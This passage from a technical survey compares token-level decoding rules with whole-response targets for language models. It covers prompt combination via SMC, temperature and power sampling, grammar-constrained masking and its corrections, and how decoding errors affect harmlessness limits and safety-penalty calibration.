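| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6 / 78.1 / 73.4 | 84.8 / 77.2 / 75.0 | 15.4 / 33.1 / 3.9 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58.3 / 54.5 / 49.7 | 73.3 / 72.8 / 71.9 | 77.2 / 75.3 / 74.2 |

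The product beat the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases and was never below the average. It helped most on examples where both prompts succeeded part of the time. A target proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities did about as well as the product.

Sampling from the average of two whole-response distributions is the same as choosing one of the two prompts by coin toss and generating the entire response with it. The expected accuracy is therefore the mean of the two accuracies, which cannot exceed the better one, and exact sampling needs no SMC. Methods that average next-token probabilities with fixed weights sample from a different distribution, because the exact rule weights each model by the probability it gave to the prefix. Two such methods, UniTE and GaC, scored below the mean accuracy of their member models when Chan and colleagues combined different models.

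The table does not separate the benefit of the product from the benefit of sampling it more accurately. For Phi on word sorting, the token-level product scored 26.2% (±1.6 points), the same as the better single prompt, and SMC raised this to 28.5% (±1.1). The whole gain, only about two points, came from correcting the token-level rule, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

With a single particle, the method reduces to the token-level rule. The product's accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and stayed level beyond ten. The average's accuracy stayed near the two prompts' mean accuracy at every particle number, as the theory predicts. For the product, runs with a higher estimate of ln Z − KL(q‖g), and therefore a closer match to the target, mostly had higher accuracy.

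Resampling contributed almost nothing. When Chan and colleagues switched it off for the smaller-probability target, accuracy changed by less than a point on each of the three tasks they tried. At ten particles, the improvement came mainly from weighting the finished responses. The average run times per example, in seconds on the JSON task, were:

| Model | One prompt | Token-level rule | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 25 particles | SMC, 75 particles |
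|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 8.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 9.14 | 26.24 |

Decoding with ten particles takes a little over twice as long as the token-level rule, but 14 to 18 times as long as a single prompt. Combining models that split text into different tokens is much slower, because the decoder has to work one byte at a time. Ten particles then take 76 to 155 seconds.

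### Temperature and powers of whole responses

A decoder can also sharpen a single model. Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales. Many people assume that this is equivalent to raising the probability of the whole response to the same power, but the two distributions differ. With α = 1/τ, the whole-response version is the power target:

g(y) = p(y)^α / Z

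The sharpened target, proportional to p(y)^α, has potential p(y)^(α−1), so it is a reward-tilted target whose reward is the model's own log-probability, up to a constant factor. Temperature sampling is the token-level rule for this target, and its step normaliser is Lₜ = Σ p(s | x)^α. For α above 1, the normaliser is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and small if many tokens are plausible. The weight identity implies that temperature sampling produces too many responses that pass through uncertain prefixes.

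*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with α = 4. A model asked for 2 + 2 begins with a plan with probability 0.4 and with a guess with probability 0.6. It answers correctly 95% of the time after a plan and 55% of the time after a guess. The four possible responses therefore have probabilities 0.38 (plan, correct), 0.02 (plan, wrong), 0.33 (guess, correct) and 0.27 (guess, wrong). Temperature sampling raises 0.4 and 0.6 to the fourth power, so it starts with a plan only 16.5% of the time. The power target instead raises the probabilities of the four complete responses to the fourth power, and it starts with a plan 55% of the time. The probability of a correct answer is 71% for the base model, 74% for temperature sampling and 86% for the power target.

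The advantage depends on how the model divides probability among responses. If it could word the correct planned answer in ten equally likely ways, each would have a probability of 0.038, and only 0.1% of responses sampled from the power target would start with a plan. The power target favours openings that lead to a few very likely responses, whether or not those are good. Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could strengthen a base model's hazardous tendencies as readily as its reasoning, and they recommend it only for models that have had safety filtering or instruction tuning.

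Kempton and Burrell measured the error for temperature and for two ways of dropping unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. The whole-response version of either method conditions the base model on never leaving the permitted sets. At each setting, the researchers had Llama 2 7B write 1,000 pairs of 100-token completions of the word "The". They then compared each pair's relative odds under the token-level rule and under the whole-response version.

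At temperature 0.86, the relative odds were off by a factor of at least 392 in half the pairs. The table groups settings that rescale by a similar amount at an average step.

| Setting | Factor reached in half of pairs | Factor reached in a tenth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 18,000 | 77 billion |
| Temperature 0.86 | 392 | 6.3 million |
| Nucleus, 0.65 | 98 | 82,000 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 26 | 2,800 |
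| Temperature 0.95 | 9.9 | 340 |
| Nucleus, 0.88 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Top-k, k = 150 | 6.6 | 125 |
| Temperature 0.98 | 2.6 | 11 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Nucleus sampling has the smallest error in each group because the probability it keeps never falls below the threshold, which limits how much the step normaliser can vary. Top-k sampling may keep almost all the probability at one step and very little at the next.

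These factors, which compare pairs of responses, also give a rough estimate of the divergence. If the summed logarithms of the step normalisers follow a bell curve, as the published figures roughly suggest, then KL(q‖g) is half their variance. That gives about 0.5 nats at temperature 0.98, 3 nats at 0.95 and 20 nats at 0.86. The last figure is the least certain because it depends on responses too rare to appear among 1,000 pairs. Chan and colleagues note that the number of responses needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with KL(g‖q), which equals KL(q‖g) under the same assumption. About 20 responses might therefore be enough to correct for temperature 0.95, while 0.86 would need hundreds of millions.

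Kempton and Burrell found the same pattern in four smaller models. They expect larger errors at the more common temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8, and smaller errors in models whose next-token probabilities are more concentrated.

Kempton and Burrell also prove that the whole-response version of temperature sampling gives the best possible trade-off between variety, measured by entropy, and average log-probability. The token-level rule adds a third term, the average of −ln Lₜ summed over the response, which serves neither aim. In tests with 15-token completions, whole-response top-k and nucleus sampling produced text with a higher log-probability than the ordinary versions at the same entropy. They could not run the same test for temperature because rejection sampling discarded nearly every sample. Log-probability is only a proxy for quality, and Gareev and colleagues found that whole-response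 versions did worse. Kempton and Burrell attribute that result mainly to differences in text length.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power target to improve reasoning without training. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly revises one response so that its distribution gradually approaches the target. The decoder writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α and then makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. Each attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block, and accepts the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

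min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The decoder then writes the next block and repeats the process.

Most of this ratio cancels because the proposals come from temperature sampling at the matching temperature, leaving the product of the step normalisers along the new text divided by the product along the old. In the 2 + 2 example, the decoder always accepts a change from a guess to a plan and accepts the reverse 16% of the time. If each attempt rewrote the whole response, ten attempts would raise the plan's share from 16.5% to 54%, close to the target's 55%. But this example involves only a few choices, and a response of several hundred tokens could need far more attempts.

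Ji and colleagues replace the revisions with an estimate of future value. They show that the exact next-token probability is proportional to p(s | x)^α · ζ(s), where ζ(s) is the average of p(z | xs)^(α−1) over completions z that the base model writes after xs. Temperature sampling sets ζ to 1 for every token. Their decoder works in blocks, with eight candidates at each step and eight rollouts per candidate. The estimates of ζ are unbiased, but rescaling them introduces a bias proportional to 1/M for M rollouts. The jackknife, a standard correction, recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn and reduces the bias to order 1/M².

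Both groups used α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), Python programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
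| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Most likely of 32 responses | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Majority vote of 16 responses | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 |
| Power sampling, MCMC | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Power sampling, rollouts | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Lowering the temperature, the token-level rule, accounts for much of the improvement. On MATH500, it gained 13 points and MCMC gained another 8. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were 19 and 6 points. Temperature sampling was sometimes better than power sampling. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 43.0% on GPQA at temperature 0.25, compared with 34.5% with MCMC and 36.4% with rollouts. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Phi-3.5-mini scored 18.2 at low temperature and 17.7 with MCMC.

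MCMC generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MCMC took 2.5 minutes per problem and the rollout method took 0.22 minutes. Power sampling preserved more variety than reinforcement learning. In eight attempts at each of 100 problems, 62.5% of the rollout method's answers were duplicates, compared with 83.3% for GRPO and 58.3% for low temperature.

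The results also suggest that at least one of the samplers is far from its target. Two exact samplers for the same distribution would have the same expected accuracy, yet the rollout method scored 13 points higher than MCMC on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B. With the 32-billion-parameter version, the rollout method scored 79.3% and MCMC 56.7%, a gap of 23 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large on 164 problems, although differences in how the methods were tested could contribute.

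Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined the samplers in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* and concluded that none of them reaches the power target with a realistic amount of computation. Rollout likelihoods raised to the power α − 1 can differ by hundreds of nats, so the average that estimates ζ depends almost entirely on the most likely rollout. The decoder then picks roughly the block whose best rollout has the highest likelihood, whatever the value of α.

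Talwar and colleagues describe MCMC as a hill climber that accepts changes whenever the likelihood rises. This explanation fits Karan and Du's version less well, because the likelihoods cancel in its acceptance ratio and only the step normalisers remain. The explanation applies to the extent that responses with large normalisers are also likely. Talwar and colleagues' plots do show revisions stalling more as α increases.

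They also tested Power-SMC, which applies SMC to the power target without estimating the future. With 64 particles at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling step. By the end of generation, the particles descended from only six distinct prefixes. On one mathematics problem, the log-likelihoods of the output hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the log-likelihoods of true samples from the target should rise with α. A simpler search without importance weights, which periodically copied the most likely partial responses, achieved most of Power-SMC's accuracy gains.

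To test the power target, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned a model to match it. Power-RLOO, their method, minimises KL(q‖g) and keeps the temperature at 1/α, so training only has to supply the missing factor ζ. The tuned model came much closer to the target than Power-SMC did, but its accuracy gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only when the base model was already reasonably good at the task. The success of power sampling is therefore weak evidence that correcting the token-level error improves reasoning, since a search for likely responses explains most of that success. Work on the target continues. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) distils the power distribution into a model, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide power sampling.

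## Hard constraints enforced one token at a time

A program can test whether each finished response satisfies a yes-or-no constraint, so mistakes in a learned reward model no longer complicate the comparison. Masking is the dominant way to make a language model obey such a constraint, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. At each step, a prefix check finds the tokens that would break the rule, and the decoder sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. For a grammar, such as a programming language's syntax, the check is a parser that reads the response as it grows. Production systems use masking to generate database queries, code that parses, and JSON, a data exchange format.

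### Exact checks, dead ends and late verdicts

A prefix check is exact if it allows every prefix of a valid response and no others. The decoder then always has a token to draw, and every response it finishes is valid. The distribution can still be wrong, as in the A/B example. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammar that accepts 17 strings, namely 00000 and every five-bit string beginning with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the case where the base model writes random bits. Each string then has a target probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time, and KL(q‖g) is about 0.75 nats.

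Park and colleagues also tested this grammar on Mixtral-8x7B, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. The model's output ended in 1 about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking. The model chose 0 as the first bit about half the time, and after that the grammar allows only 00000, which ends in 0.

Other checks are too permissive and accept prefixes that cannot be completed into a valid response. Suppose a database query has to name a column and then a table that contains it. The user may read only the table of guests, which lists ages but no salaries. A parser that checks only whether a column exists somewhere in the database accepts both "age" and "salary". If the base model writes "salary" 60% of the time, then 60% of responses reach a dead end, where the parser rejects every table and the step normaliser is zero. The decoder can then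 give up or restart until a response succeeds. Restarting removes the invalid responses, but the valid ones still appear in the proportions that masking gives them.

A response can also get stuck while the check still finds a legal token. Lipkin and colleagues take an example from Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, in which no word may have more than five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" is allowed to add a space or a full stop but gives both a tiny probability, so the step normaliser is also tiny one token after the mistake.

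A prefix check does little to enforce some constraints. If the response must contain a certain phrase, any unfinished text can still satisfy the rule, so even an exact check allows every token except an end token before the phrase appears. This mask keeps the model from finishing too early but doesn't make the phrase likely. Other rules, such as passing a test, may apply only to a finished program. In these cases the decoder samples from the base model nearly to the end, and the constraint takes effect only when the decoder filters or weights the finished samples.

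Lipkin and colleagues rule out checks that are too strict, because no weighting could restore the valid responses that such a check excludes.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which a larger model accepts or rejects, but it does not remove the masking error. Nie and colleagues prove that standard systems combining speculative decoding with grammar constraints still sample from the masked distribution rather than from the base model conditioned on the grammar.

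### Learning the future value from earlier responses

Park and colleagues call the future value under a grammar "expected future grammaticality" and the task of sampling from the exact target "grammar-aligned decoding". Their algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), initially estimates the future value with masking's provisional score, then lowers the estimate using its own previous outputs.

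Let c(x) be the current estimate for the prefix x, equal to 1 for every prefix that the parser allows and 0 for the rest. The decoder writes a response, drawing each token s with probability proportional to p(s | x) · c(xs). It then works backwards through that response from the last token to the first, replacing the estimate at each prefix with

c(x) = Σ p(s | x) · c(xs)

This is the recursion for future values, applied only along the path the decoder has just taken. The next response uses the new estimates.

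In the A/B example, the first response begins with A 90% of the time, as with masking. If it begins with A, the update lowers c(A) from 1 to its true value of 0.1, and the probability of A in the next response falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or 47%. Once a later response begins with B, c(B) falls to 0.9 and the probability of A settles at exactly 50%. If the first response begins with B instead, the update moves the probability of A further from 50%, to 91%, where it stays until a response begins with A.

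Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true future values and converge to them as the number of responses grows, but convergence takes many responses. The estimates apply to only one prompt, and the first response is no better than masking. The algorithm learns only about prefixes it has visited, and long responses rarely share more than their opening tokens.

*AdapTrack* (2025), which presents a competing decoder, measured how much ASAp's learning helps in practice. For any sampler q that produces only valid responses, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) − ln Z, so the divergence from the base model ranks samplers by their distance from the target even when Z is unknown. On two of four datasets, ASAp was about as far from the target as plain masking. It did much better than masking only on the binary-string grammar, which has few prefixes to learn. AdapTrack came closer to the target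 than either on all four.

Sufficiently simple grammars don't require learning the future value. Nie and colleagues use dynamic programming to calculate the correction exactly for finite sets of strings, regular grammars and balanced brackets.

### SMC steering

SMC steering, by Lew and colleagues, uses the step normaliser to identify unpromising particles instead of estimating the future value. It runs the SMC loop with masking as the proposal, so a low normaliser reduces a particle's weight. Suppose only spaces and punctuation are allowed after "mortg", and the model gives them a total probability of 0.0001. The particle's weight falls to a ten-thousandth of its previous value, and resampling almost certainly replaces it with a particle containing "loan".

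SMC steering changes the usual resampling step, which often fills the set with identical copies. It tries several continuations of each particle and then selects from this larger pool without replacement. Loula and colleagues compared the two schemes on database queries. Accuracy was 0.620 for ordinary resampling with ten particles and 0.607 for SMC steering with five particles and three continuations of each. The confidence intervals overlap, so the choice of scheme seems to matter little on this task.

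### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Masking requires deciding whether each token is allowed, in a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens. Programmers can compute the whole mask quickly for regular and context-free grammars, but usually not for an arbitrary check such as a simulation. Lipkin and colleagues avoid the full mask by drawing a token from the base model and testing only that one. If it fails, the decoder removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as it would under masking.

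This shortcut does not produce the step normaliser, which SMC needs for its weights. The decoder therefore estimates it by continuing to draw until it accepts a second token. It discards this token, which may be the same as the first. Let R be the total base probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n the number of tokens rejected in both rounds. The estimate is

L̂ = (1 − R) / (n + 1)

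Suppose there are two tokens, and the only valid one has probability 0.3, so the true normaliser is 0.3. The estimate is 1 with probability 0.09, 0.5 with probability 0.21, and 0.15 with probability 0.7, so its average is also 0.3. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is always unbiased, and SMC with unbiased weight estimates converges to the same target.

The decoder typically tests two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, the only one where the full mask was feasible to compute, a response took 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.91 seconds using the full mask. The number of tests grows when the base model's most probable tokens are invalid, so the method runs faster with models that already tend to follow the rule.

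The table gives average scores on five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Masking generates one response. Filtering draws ten complete responses from the base model and keeps the valid ones. Prefix filtering is a form of SMC that also draws ten responses from the base model, but drops each one as soon as it fails the check. The last column shows SMC with the new sampler and five particles.

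| Task | Base model | Masking | Filtering | Prefix filtering | New sampler with SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (text-to-SQL) | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.903 |
| Goal inference | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.205 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.990 |

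SMC improved on masking in the first three tasks and made no difference in the last two. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the prefix checks for molecules and patterns are exact, so masking never runs into a dead end on those tasks. But the pattern-matching score measures only whether the string fits the pattern. A sampler with an exact check gets a nearly perfect score however badly it distorts the distribution, so that result doesn't show that the distortion was small. The JSON score also measures only validity, and SMC's gain on it comes from escaping dead ends.

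For database queries, the simplest method, filtering ten finished responses, scored 0.600, almost as high as the most elaborate, SMC with the new sampler. It took 2.8 seconds per query, about half as long as SMC. The base model writes valid SQL often enough for filtering to work.

### Separating weights, checks and resampling

Loula and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this question, because they added the parts of the correction one at a time. A grammar supplied the mask in three of their four domains. In all four, they also scored the unfinished responses with a second check that was too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary.

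| Domain | Task | Grammar | Costly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | State an agent's goal in a planning language | Planning syntax (STRIPS) | Simulate the agent's plan and compare the result with the goal |
| Molecular synthesis | Write a new drug-like molecule as text | Chemical notation (SMILES) | Validate the partial molecule |
| Data science | Write Python to solve a data problem | None | Run the complete statements on a test case |
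| Text-to-SQL | Turn a question into a database query | SQL syntax | Check that each column belongs to a queried table |

The base model for the data science task was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which wrote grammatical Python without a mask. The other tasks used Llama 3.1 8B. Every method that uses weights or a compute-heavy check used ten particles. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard index of drug-likeness between 0 and 1.

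| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, costly check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, weights, costly check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
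| All four | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Weight correction alone raised text-to-SQL accuracy from 0.559 to 0.597 and the molecule score from 0.189 to 0.228, but did not improve goal inference. Adding a compute-intensive check to masking helped more, raising the molecule score from 0.189 to 0.392 and more than tripling goal inference accuracy. With such a check in place, weight correction helped only text-to-SQL. Unlike weight correction, such checks change the target, because they add information about which responses are correct. Resampling, added last, gave large gains in goal inference and molecules, a smaller gain in data science, and none in text-to-SQL.

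Loula and colleagues describe the gains from weight correction as modest compared with those from the other components. They suggest that masking may distort these formal outputs less than it distorts ordinary prose.

The goal-inference figures from Loula and colleagues may also mean that the token-level error in this task is large, and that ten or even 50 weighted responses are too few to correct it. Masking with weights has the same target whether or not the program resamples, yet the two versions scored 0.083 and 0.401 with ten particles, and 0.069 and 0.595 with 50. As with the two power samplers, gaps this large suggest that at least one version was far from the target. It is more likely to be the version without resampling, which can only choose among finished responses and fails if masking almost never produces the ones the target favours. Loula and colleagues measured closeness to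 the target only for methods that include the computationally intensive check, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

For those methods, they estimated ln Z − KL(q‖g) over 100 runs on the problem of median difficulty in each domain. Leaving out the weights put the output significantly further from the target in all four domains. Resampling brought it significantly closer in goal inference and data science, but made no significant difference for molecules or text-to-SQL. One problem per domain is weak evidence for a general claim. Oddly, resampling raised the molecule score from 0.404 to 0.577 without bringing the output significantly closer to the target.

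The correlation between a response's weight and its score is a broader measure of whether better responses get more weight. It was higher for the full method than for the same method without resampling in goal inference (0.79 against 0.68), molecules (0.83 against 0.57) and data science (0.37 against 0.29). In text-to-SQL it was about 0.8 for both.

Resampling also saved computation. In molecules, data science and text-to-SQL, the full method with five particles did about as well as, or better than, the version without resampling with 50. The computationally heavy checks added at most about 30 milliseconds per token. With all the components, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.517 on molecules, well above the 8-billion-parameter model with masking alone. In text-to-SQL it scored only 0.348, so steering did not make up for the small model's limitations on that task.

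### Markov chains, and training instead

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a Markov chain method, similar to Karan and Du's for power sampling, to sample under constraints. In the simplest version, the chain starts from a response generated with the mask and proposes complete new responses generated the same way. As in power sampling, the probability of accepting a new response depends on the ratio of its product of step normalisers to that of the old response. If the mask guarantees validity, every response in the chain is valid, so the user can stop at any time.

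In the A/B example, the chain always accepts a change from A to B and accepts the reverse one time in nine. The share of responses beginning with B rises from 10% to 18% after one attempt and 46% after ten, and approaches 50% with more attempts. Importance sampling with ten responses reaches only 38%. However, the chain must make its attempts one after another, while a graphics card can generate ten particles at once. The chain is also slow to leave a poor response if the mask rarely proposes a better one, a weakness it shares with final weighting.

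*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to work well under the mask instead of correcting the sampler. The reward, computed with a frozen copy of the model, combines the likelihood of the output given the input with the likelihood of recovering the input from the output. Either likelihood alone rewards a different kind of degenerate text. Across three tasks and three model sizes, training improved masked greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average. On two of the tasks, the trained model matched or beat importance sampling and SMC, which generated ten times as much text. The method is useful for anyone who wants accurate outputs and can retrain the model, but these results don't show that the model samples from the constrained target, since the reward optimizes a different objective.

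### From form to meaning

*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) applies SMC to ordinary language, using it to make sentences follow a given parse tree. A syntactic tagger scores each token. Agreement with the tree, measured by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, rises from 12 to about 93 for GPT-2 Large and from 35 to about 93 for Llama 3 8B.

In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy and colleagues steer chat models that help people practise English. A reply might have to contain "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, and no mask can usefully enforce that rule. The provisional score is therefore higher for particles in which "enjoy" has appeared, and a parser checks the finished reply. On five such constructions, the success rate of a model with half a billion parameters rose from 58% to as much as 98%. The best earlier result from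 prompting alone was 91%, with a model 140 times larger.

GPT-5-nano judged whether the construction was present, and a second model agreed with it 94.5% of the time. The disagreements may partly reflect that some skills in the teaching syllabus concern meaning, such as using "but" for an unexpected contrast. Although a parser can find the word "but", McCurdy and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may differ on whether the contrast is unexpected.

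Formal constraints are good for testing samplers because the check is right by definition, so a bad result must come from the base model or the sampling. However, an output can pass the check and still be wrong. In Loula and colleagues' text-to-SQL test, the mask enforced correct syntax, but 44% of the queries failed to return the right answer.

The experiments here cannot establish how large the token-level error would be for a constraint on meaning, such as giving no dangerous advice. Almost any opening can still lead to a harmless response. For example, a sentence that begins to explain how to mix two chemicals may end by warning the reader not to. An exact prefix check would therefore allow nearly everything until the harmful text had been written, and the sampler would depend almost entirely on the probability of a harmless ending, which is the future value that masking ignores. The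 conjecture that masking distorts prose more than code is consistent with this reasoning, but the experiments do not test it. A constraint defined by a safety classifier would also add the classifier's mistakes.

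## When the error matters for harmlessness

The same token-level error can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the harmlessness constraint requires and how the decoder enforces it. In the A/B example, masking distorted the mix of safe responses but let no unsafe ones through, whereas a soft penalty applied only at the last token raised the unsafe share from 38% to 50%.

### Four meanings of a harmlessness constraint

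Suppose a check labels each finished response y as harmless or violating, and c(y) measures how harmful y is. Keeping the model harmless can then mean four things.

| Requirement | In symbols | What the token-level error can change |
|---|---|---|
| No violation ever | q(y) = 0 for every violating y | Only which harmless responses appear, if the decoder enforces the check |
| Violation rate below a limit | q(violating) ≤ α | How often harm occurs |
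| Average cost below a limit | E_q[c(y)] ≤ τ | How often harm occurs and how bad it is |
| Penalised cost, no limit | Reward r(y) − λ·c(y) | The same, with no limit to reveal it |

A decoder that tests each finished response and never returns a violating one meets the first requirement, however crude its next-token rule. This is easiest when the check is a formal rule. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) defines toxic text by a list of banned words, which break down into 871 suspicious tokens, some of which are bad only next to certain others. A program can check the response against such a list during generation. If a learned estimate only adjusts the probabilities and no step enforces the rule, violations get through. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that methods that track a formal constraint exactly satisfied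 it 100% of the time, while earlier methods such as FUDGE satisfied it between 47.0% and 98.8% of the time.

The second requirement allows violating responses up to a total probability of α. If the base model exceeds this limit, the closest distribution that meets it reduces the total probability of violating responses to α and keeps the relative probabilities within the harmless and violating groups unchanged. Its potential is 1 for harmless responses and a constant k for violating ones. In the A/B example, a limit of 5% requires k ≈ 0.0116, but a token-level rule that applies this k only at the second token produces violations 8.5% of the time.

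That overshoot is not specific to these numbers. If the base model would violate with probability v from a given prefix, a penalty applied at the last token leaves a violation rate of kv/(1 − v + kv). For k below 1 this function is convex in v, so its average over prefixes is at least its value at the average v, which is the target's rate. A last-token penalty on a yes-or-no harm therefore never violates less often than the target does. Other token-level rules can err towards less harm, as DeRa did when it extrapolated beyond the aligned model.

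A limit on the rate must also specify which prompts it covers. A rate of 1% over all prompts could mean 1% on each prompt, or 50% on one prompt in fifty and 0% on the rest.

Average cost is an even weaker guide to how often harm occurs. Suppose positive costs mark harmful responses and the limit on average cost is −2. A sampler whose responses cost −5 nine times in ten and +20 otherwise averages −2.5 and meets the limit, while one whose responses all cost −1 fails it even though none of them is harmful. If the operator sets a fixed penalty and no limit, there is no target to compare the outcome with, and a token-level error acts like a weaker or stronger penalty than the one the operator set.

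### Late harm and rare safe endings

A rule that can recognise harm only near the end of a response has to steer towards a safe ending from whatever tokens came before, which works if the base model is still likely enough to finish safely. The table uses the A/B example, in which the base model starts with A 90% of the time and responses starting with B are safe 90% of the time. The potential for unsafe responses stays at 0.01, and only the chance of a safe ending after A varies. Each figure is the share of unsafe responses.

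| Safe ending after A | Base model | Exact target | Penalty at last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9.1% | 82% |

The timing of the penalty hardly matters in the first row. In the last row, the late rule still produces mostly unsafe text despite a hundredfold penalty, because by the time it acts, the safe token after A is a thousand times less likely than the unsafe one. The exact target mostly avoids A in that case. This failure requires both late detection and rare safe endings.

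Harm is detected latest when it exists only in the whole text. For example, an answer might spread dangerous instructions over several steps, each of which would be unremarkable in a chemistry lesson. A classifier that reads unfinished text has no basis for flagging the answer until the last step appears, and by then a harmless ending may require the model to abandon its explanation partway through. A slur, by contrast, appears within a token or two, so a rule that acts only on the current token can avoid it.

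### Small leaks over many tokens

A safeguard with a low failure rate per token can still fail over a long response. If each token has a 0.1% chance of starting a violation, independently of the others, a 500-token response contains at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To keep that probability to 1%, the chance per token would have to be about 0.002%.

A token-level rule can let violations through if it uses a soft penalty that never reduces a bad token's probability to zero, or a classifier that sometimes misses. If the rule only sets a tolerance at each step, these violations can accumulate over a long response. The exact rule for a sequence-level target prevents this because the target fixes the total violation rate for the finished response, whatever its length.

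The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Suppose the leak occurs at 1% per token on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. The average per token is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of 500-token responses contain a violation. Almost every response to the affected prompts contains one, which may be worse for the people who send those prompts.

Leakage is also easy to miss in a short test. At a leakage rate of 0.1% per token, a 20-token continuation contains a violation only 2% of the time. Much of the detoxification evidence discussed below comes from continuations of about that length.

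### A penalty calibrated on whole responses

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, is aimed at the third requirement, an average cost below a limit τ. It replaces hand-tuning of the penalty λ with a calculation. For each λ, define

D(λ) = β · E[ln E_p exp((r(y) − λ·c(y))/β)] + λ·τ

where the outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over the base model's responses. The slope of D at λ is τ minus the average cost under the target with penalty λ. D is convex, and the binary search mentioned earlier looks for its lowest point, where the average cost equals the limit. If the target already meets the limit without a penalty, the answer is λ = 0.

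The search reweights one fixed set of base-model responses, so it doesn't need new text for each λ. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for a mismatch between these prompts and later ones, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the set and kept the 97.5th percentile of the results. The repeated searches took about two minutes.

They then checked whether best-of-20 selection with the score r − λc met the limit. Best-of-n is not an exact sampler for the reward-tilted target, so this was a real test. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average cost without any penalty was −3.503, and tighter limits gave these results:

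| Limit τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Best-of-20 met every limit that had a solution. The table shows a margin of about 0.13 in most rows, although Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as the boundary between meeting the limit and breaking it. Interpolating between the rows suggests that λ ≈ 0.42 would have been enough for a limit of −4, where the calibration chose 0.61. Choosing a high percentile probably explains part of this. The penalty grows quickly, jumping to 17.4, as the limit approaches the lowest cost that the base model's own responses allow. A further test on Llama 3.1 8B also met its limit.

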